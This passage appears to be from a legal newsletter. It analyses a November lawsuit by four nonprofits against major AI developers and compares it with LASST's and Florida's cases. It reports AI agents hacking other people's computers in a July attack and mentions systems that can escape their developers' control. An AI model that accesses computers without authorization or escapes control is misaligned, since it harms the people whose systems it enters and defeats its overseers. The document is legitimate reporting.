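On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, which had written to Congress about the hack in July. LASST isn't a plaintiff, but Whitmer and Harrow are among the lawyers.

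The nonprofits challenge five practices under the UCL, which Bot Mutiny lists as follows:

- recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI
- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
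- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Only the fourth closely matches LASST's case. It omits the word "knowingly", so the nonprofits might not need the hardest part of LASST's argument. But it covers "deploying" a system, and most of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The companies could argue that testing a model internally isn't deploying it. LASST's requested order avoids this problem because it isn't limited to deployed agents.

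The fifth practice requires only that a system can escape, not that it has hacked anything or caused other harm. The first two go further, because they would make the companies' main research goals unlawful however carefully the companies pursued them. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs write that the companies "must be stopped".

Reuters reported that they want an order barring further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People could presumably keep using the existing versions. The access ban LASST seeks would not stop OpenAI from developing its products.

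Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". These statements make it hard for the companies to claim that nobody warned them, but they are weaker evidence that a particular practice is dangerous enough to ban. Altman's remark is also more than ten years old and sounds at least half like a joke.

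To show an "unlawful" practice, the plaintiffs must also name the law the companies are breaking. LASST can point to CDAFA for hacking, but no California statute expressly forbids building superintelligence or using AI to improve AI.

The nonprofits also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with health, safety or property that affects a whole community. Courts have applied nuisance law to new kinds of harm, including lead paint in California homes, but that paint was already poisoning children. To stop a future nuisance, a plaintiff generally has to show that the harm is likely, and experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

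Standing is a problem in this case too, since the four groups, like LASST, have to prove their own injury. Public Citizen's July letter could help because the group wrote it more than three months before suing, so the companies would find it harder to dismiss as work done for the lawsuit.

On November 13, the day after the nonprofits filed, Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any of the companies. The case had probably not progressed much by December 5, because even if the nonprofits served every company on the day they filed, the first responses wouldn't normally be due until December 14.

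CBS News reported that another plaintiff has sued with the opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Competitors take a legal risk if they agree among themselves to slow down. A court order that stopped all of them wouldn't depend on such an agreement, which is one practical argument for asking a court to stop five companies at once.

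### How the three requests compare

| | LASST | Florida | Four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of request | September 29 | September 28 | November 12 |
| Defendants | OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation | Five OpenAI organizations and Sam Altman | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business |
| Main law | UCL, relying on CDAFA and on unfairness | Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, with negligence and public nuisance | UCL, with public nuisance |
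| Conduct the order would forbid | Knowing unauthorized access to computers, and unlawful or unfair practices | Developing models without independent guardrails, offering ChatGPT to minors, misleading safety claims | Further development of the companies' most advanced AI |
| Could OpenAI keep building new models? | Yes | Only with independent guardrails | No |
| Order requested before trial? | None reported | Yes | None reported |

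Florida's request is narrower than the nonprofits' because OpenAI could resume development once it had independent guardrails. It would still intrude on OpenAI much more than LASST's access ban, since an outsider would have to approve how the company develops models. As a state enforcing its own consumer protection law, Florida can get into court most easily, but LASST's proposed order is the easiest to justify because no company has a right to break into other people's computers.

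The November suit could help LASST by making its request look modest. It could also hurt LASST, because OpenAI might tell the judge that the suit shows what LASST's lawyers really want and that they would use the vague ban on "unfair" practices to get it. LASST could respond by dropping that ban from its request and keeping the one on unauthorized access.

Because Florida is the only one of the three known to have asked for an order before trial, the judge in its case will probably rule first. A ruling there wouldn't bind a California court, but LASST could learn from OpenAI's arguments against the motion how the company plans to explain the hack. If Florida won the halt to development, OpenAI could tell the San Francisco judge that another court was already restraining it and that LASST's injunction would add little.
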